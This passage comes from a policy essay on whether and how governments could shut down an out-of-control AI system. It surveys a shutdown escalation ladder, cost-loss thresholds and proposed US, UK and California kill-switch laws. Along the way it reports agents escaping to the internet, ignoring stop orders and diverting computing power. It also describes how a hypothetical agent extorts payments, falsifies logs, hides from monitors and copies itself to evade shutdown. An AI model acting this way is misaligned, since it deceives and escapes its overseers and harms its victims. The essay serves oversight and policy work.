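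The exercise cannot show how long real officials would hesitate. RAND's analysts used notes of the discussions to identify the issues that they thought had decided the players' judgements. Their report does not include votes, timings or a count of players who would have ordered a shutdown in the first turn. The scenario also answers the hardest question for the players, who learn in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. In a real crisis, investigators might need a month to establish this, and some of the cabinet might still not believe them. The players also did not risk their jobs by making the wrong decision. The exercise is good evidence of what a government would wish it had prepared, which is what RAND ran it to find out.

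### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

The players had reason to doubt that they could carry out a shutdown, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues dated 28 October 2026. They conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly step at the top.

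| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
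| 4 | Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it, or the system has compromised it |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

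The top step has a high C because a data centre often houses many companies' computers, which would all lose mains power together. Its e is uncertain because in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection, on-site backup power kept them running. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown on an unwilling firm is through the courts, so even a quick decision could take a long time to carry out.

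Officials would need the electricity step only if the earlier steps had failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four ways those steps could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned its own passwords and monitoring against its owners. Or people may be unable to agree quickly enough that control has been lost. In that last case, even if every switch worked and every official was willing to use it, they would spend the time arguing about whether the situation was one the switch was meant for.

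In their deliberately modest example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading company's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cybersecurity work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments that it labels consulting fees. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm, which does, sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

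In several earlier cases, officials were reassured by an instrument that had failed by accident, such as the water gauge at Fukushima. A capable AI system could create false reassurance on purpose, and could also persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile system would try to cause all four failures, so they are not independent.

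The value of a clean log depends on whether the system could have rewritten it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a system is out of control, and asks for its logs. A safe system produces a clean log 95 times in 100. An out-of-control system that cannot alter its logs produces a clean one only 10 times in 100, so a clean log lowers the official's estimate to about 0.2 per cent. If the out-of-control system can rewrite its logs, it will also produce a clean one 95 times in 100, and the estimate should stay at 2 per cent. If the threshold for action is 1 per cent, a clean log justifies waiting only in the first case.

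The better evidence is whatever the system cannot edit, such as reports from victims like Hugging Face or traffic records that another company keeps.

Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that the whole ladder has a limit. Cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, so their argument covers only systems that can't spread that fast.

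### What a warning would consist of

Before anyone debates shutting down an AI system, someone has to present evidence that it is dangerous. The evidence will probably be a test result, a monitoring alert or a report of odd behaviour in ordinary use, and each can have a harmless explanation.

| Evidence | Alarming explanation | Innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
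| In a test, a model deceives its overseers or resists being shut down | It would do the same in real use | The test was artificial or badly set up, or invited the behaviour | Repeating the test with the invitation removed |
| A monitor reports an agent using unapproved accounts or connections | The agent is escaping supervision | The monitor is oversensitive, or someone left the access open | Checking who granted the access, in records the agent cannot change |
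| In use, an agent ignores an order to stop | It is pursuing its own aims | It lost track of an instruction, or a person misused the account | Replaying the session with the same instructions |

The 2026 break-ins illustrate the second row. An article from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu of California contrasts OpenAI's models, which exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, with Anthropic's, which used a connection that an outside supplier had wrongly left open. It quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, who thinks vulnerable systems are now so easy to find that an AI can discover them by accident.

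A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make agents behave as intended. It ignored her repeated instructions, and she had to stop it herself. That month another agent, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and no one offered an explanation. The commentary treats three such incidents in three weeks as a pattern that ends the debate about rogue AI. There may be a pattern, but the count means little without knowing how many agents were running. If a million agents are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mishap in a given week, we should expect about three incidents in three weeks.

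Several warnings can be much stronger evidence than one if they do not share an innocent cause. Suppose the chance that a system is out of control is initially one in a thousand, and each of three signs is five times as likely if the system is out of control as if it is not. If the signs are independent, together they raise the probability to about 11 per cent. If all three came from a single badly configured test, they count as one sign, and the probability is only about 0.5 per cent. An official whose threshold for ordering a shutdown lies between those figures should check whether the reports have a common source before asking for a fourth.

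### How strong the evidence would have to be

Under the cost-loss rule, shutting a system down is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is greater than C/(eL), where C is the cost of the shutdown, L is the loss if the danger strikes, and e is the fraction of that loss the shutdown would prevent. There is no agreed estimate of C for an AI shutdown, so the cost of a documented outage has to stand in for it. The 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Losing one company's models today would probably cost less than $4 billion, since the lights and water pumps would still work. But the blackout lasted four days at most, and investigators might keep a suspect model offline for weeks.

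The thresholds below are illustrations that assume the danger, if real, would cost $1 trillion. They vary with the cost of the shutdown and how much of the harm it would prevent.

| Cost of the shutdown | Prevents all the harm | Prevents half | Prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion (few users depend on it) | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| $4 billion (comparable to the blackout) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
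| $40 billion (much of the economy depends on it) | 4% | 8% | 40% |

An official should act on a 1 in 2,500 chance in the top left corner, but she needs close to an even chance in the bottom right. She may never get odds that high from an ambiguous warning about a new kind of danger. The danger is the same in both corners, which differ only in how many people rely on the system and how much of the harm a shutdown can still prevent.

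C and e are both likely to change for the worse. Suppose that C starts at $4 billion and doubles every year as more businesses build on the model, while e starts at 1 and halves every year as copies and similar systems spread. The threshold then quadruples every year, from 0.4 per cent to 1.6, 6.4 and 25.6, and passes 100 per cent after four years. From then on, even proof could not justify the order. This may be too pessimistic, because a system that runs more of the economy can also do more damage. If L also doubles every year, the threshold reaches only 6.4 per cent after four years, still sixteen times its starting value.

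Copies that keep running reduce e, the share of the harm that a shutdown order prevents, by an amount that is hard to guess. If an agent runs in ten data centres and an order stops nine copies, the harm might fall by nine tenths if each copy was robbing different victims. But if the remaining copy can do all the damage by itself, or replace the other nine by the next day, the order prevents almost nothing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so they cannot be shut off at a single point, and that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

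A government can do more about C. RAND's players wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a hospital that can switch to an older model within an hour loses little when the newer one is turned off. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a debate on 16 June in which the chair of the UK Parliament's national security committee wanted to limit how many customers in one sector a single technology supplier could serve, so that its failure would not cripple the whole sector. He was thinking of cyberattacks, but the same limit would make it less disruptive to turn a supplier off deliberately.

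### The case against acting quickly

If doctors, pharmacists or emergency call handlers relied on a model, shutting it down because of a false alarm might cause some patients to die. Businesses would be unable to fulfil some contracts, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the American proposal has raised worries about business continuity. A shutdown could also weaken defences against AI-enabled attacks. In every run of RAND's exercise, some players argued that stopping such attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and an order that switched off a widely used model might disable both the attacks and the defences.

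An off switch is also a security risk. In the June debate, an MP described the alarm in Norway and Denmark when officials realised that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled whole public transport networks. Anyone who requires every large AI system to have an off switch must also prevent criminals and hostile governments from using it. Some of RAND's players raised similar concerns about security, and about civil rights.

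Sceptics also object that L is speculative. *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (LBC, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Neither man can point to a record of past cases. Smith and colleagues chose to study loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large, but they admit that nobody is sure what form it would take.

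An official deciding whether to shut down an AI system needs to know how likely it is that the alert about that system is real. Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent over the decade would not help her much, even if it were exactly right. Spread evenly, it is about 0.02 per cent a week for all AI systems together, and it doesn't indicate which system to switch off or when.

Very large values of L also make the cost-loss rule useless. If the loss is $100 trillion and a shutdown costs $4 billion and works perfectly, the threshold probability is 1 in 25,000. Nearly any alert would exceed it, so officials following the rule would order shutdowns constantly, and people would soon stop obeying them.

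This is a good objection to justifying shutdowns by the risk of human extinction, but it is much weaker for the mid-sized firm in the Brown paper. Suppose that stopping the firm's agent would cost $10 million, that the agent could do $1 billion of damage, and that stopping it would prevent half of that. Stopping it is then worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 2 per cent, a calculation that requires no speculation about extinction. The sceptics' arguments are strongest against switching off a model that thousands of other products depend on, which is also the order officials would find hardest to give.

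### The proposed shutdown laws

On 23 July 2026, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on the subject on 18 September (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The table compares these with the rule OpenAI adopted for its own staff in August.

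| Proposal or rule | What permits a shutdown | Who decides | What protects that person from blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | A "covered incident" has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Nothing |
| Amendment NC12 (UK) | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI in a data centre has helped to cause a breach posing a catastrophic risk | The Secretary of State | Nothing |
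| California's executive order | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| OpenAI's internal rule | A most-serious alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | Staff, with stopping as the default | The rule itself, since anyone who stops the work is following it |

The American bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, run by companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Each company would have to keep the technical means to stop its system and would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Secretary could then order anything from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown, as long as the order was proportionate to the incident. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, so an appeal could not add to the execution delay.

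Four kinds of event count as a covered incident, unless they happen during structured testing: interference with an order to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The Secretary must also determine that the incident "has occurred", so the emergency power does not cover a warning that an incident may be coming.

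The bill's list of triggers is too broad in one place and too narrow in another. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which, read literally, could include an agent that deletes someone's emails. But the attack on Hugging Face, which the bill's supporters cite as a reason for it, began inside a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it was exempt. They could also argue that the research model responsible was never on sale. The government could reply that the testing ended when the agents got out, but the agents would still be running while the two sides argued over the definition.

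The bill would probably not cover the firm in the Brown paper's example either, because the firm is too small. The developer that licensed the model to it is large enough, but has no control over the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism is a little harsh, since the bill requires companies to have a working switch, but the switch is not much use if the company that has it doesn't control the version in use.

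The penalties for defying a shutdown order may not be enough to make the largest companies obey. Fines would reach up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from the model could leave it on and still have revenue left after paying the fines, though the Attorney General could also sue.

Neither the bill nor the British amendment requires the official to act once the trigger has been met. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, either of whom could ask for more evidence. Both also require explanations mainly from officials who act. An American Secretary who ordered a shutdown would have to report the reasons to Congress, and a British one would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. An official who read the same evidence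 and did nothing would not have to report on that decision. If being answerable makes people more cautious about imposing harm, as Tetlock and Boettger found, these rules discourage shutdowns more than inaction. Requiring a report on every covered incident, whether or not an order followed, would make officials answerable for both choices.

The American bill contains nothing like the protection from lawsuits that investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended for grid operators. The British amendment would let the High Court order compensation for a company that challenged the action taken against it. That is fair to the company and might make the power easier to accept, but it would also let the public see how much a minister's false alarm had cost.

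The British amendment has the better trigger of the two for unclear evidence, because a minister would need only reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to cause a breach with a "reasonable likelihood" of leading to catastrophe. But nobody has defined what probability counts as a "reasonable likelihood", so one careful minister could read it as 5 per cent and another as 50 per cent. The amendment also covers execution well, since data centres would have to have secure channels for receiving the order and hold regular drills.

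Sobel's clause did not become law. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried again in the House of Lords, arguing that the government still had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government refused, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is an argument that e is low, and it is right about a model running in another country. It is much less convincing about the case the amendment described, in which an agent in a London data centre is attacking British hospitals.

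The government then proposed its own power in an amendment of 19 October, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent their recurrence. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* reports that the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such powers could shorten recognition delay considerably, but they would not give ministers any new authority to stop a danger they had recognised.

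Newsom's order gave two California agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law might require a kill switch, but did not impose one itself. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the advisers five days after he signed it. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required a kill switch and outside safety audits. The weaker law he signed in 2025, SB 53, makes companies report critical safety incidents, but only those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Most of the 2026 break-ins would not qualify. The agencies were also to advise on widening that reporting duty, which could matter more than the kill switch because nobody will use one for an incident they don't know about.

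The American bill was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Congress could pass that bill without deciding who may shut down an AI system.

### Criteria for escalating

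Proposals for a switch are more common than published criteria for when to move from one step to the next. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. This distinction matches the two quantities that raise the threshold. If regaining control is costly, C is high and the question is whether the evidence justifies acting. If it is impossible, e is close to zero, a shutdown order is a waste of time, and Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience that limits what the AI can attack. An official will seldom know in the first week which kind of incident she is facing.

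OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the nearest thing to a fixed trigger, and it works because stopping a training run on a false alarm loses only some hours of computing. Nobody could apply the same rule to a model with millions of customers, because half an hour of uncertainty would be enough to cut off hospitals that had done nothing wrong.

The same default could govern smaller steps. Suppose that blocking a model's agents from the internet, while leaving the model itself available, costs a twentieth as much as a full shutdown and prevents half as much harm. Its threshold is then a tenth as high, at 0.04 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. The American bill lists such measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and moving its users to an earlier version, and would let them begin on evidence of a "credible risk", before any incident. But it only tells the Secretary to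 consider requiring companies to be able to take them, and it doesn't define a credible risk.
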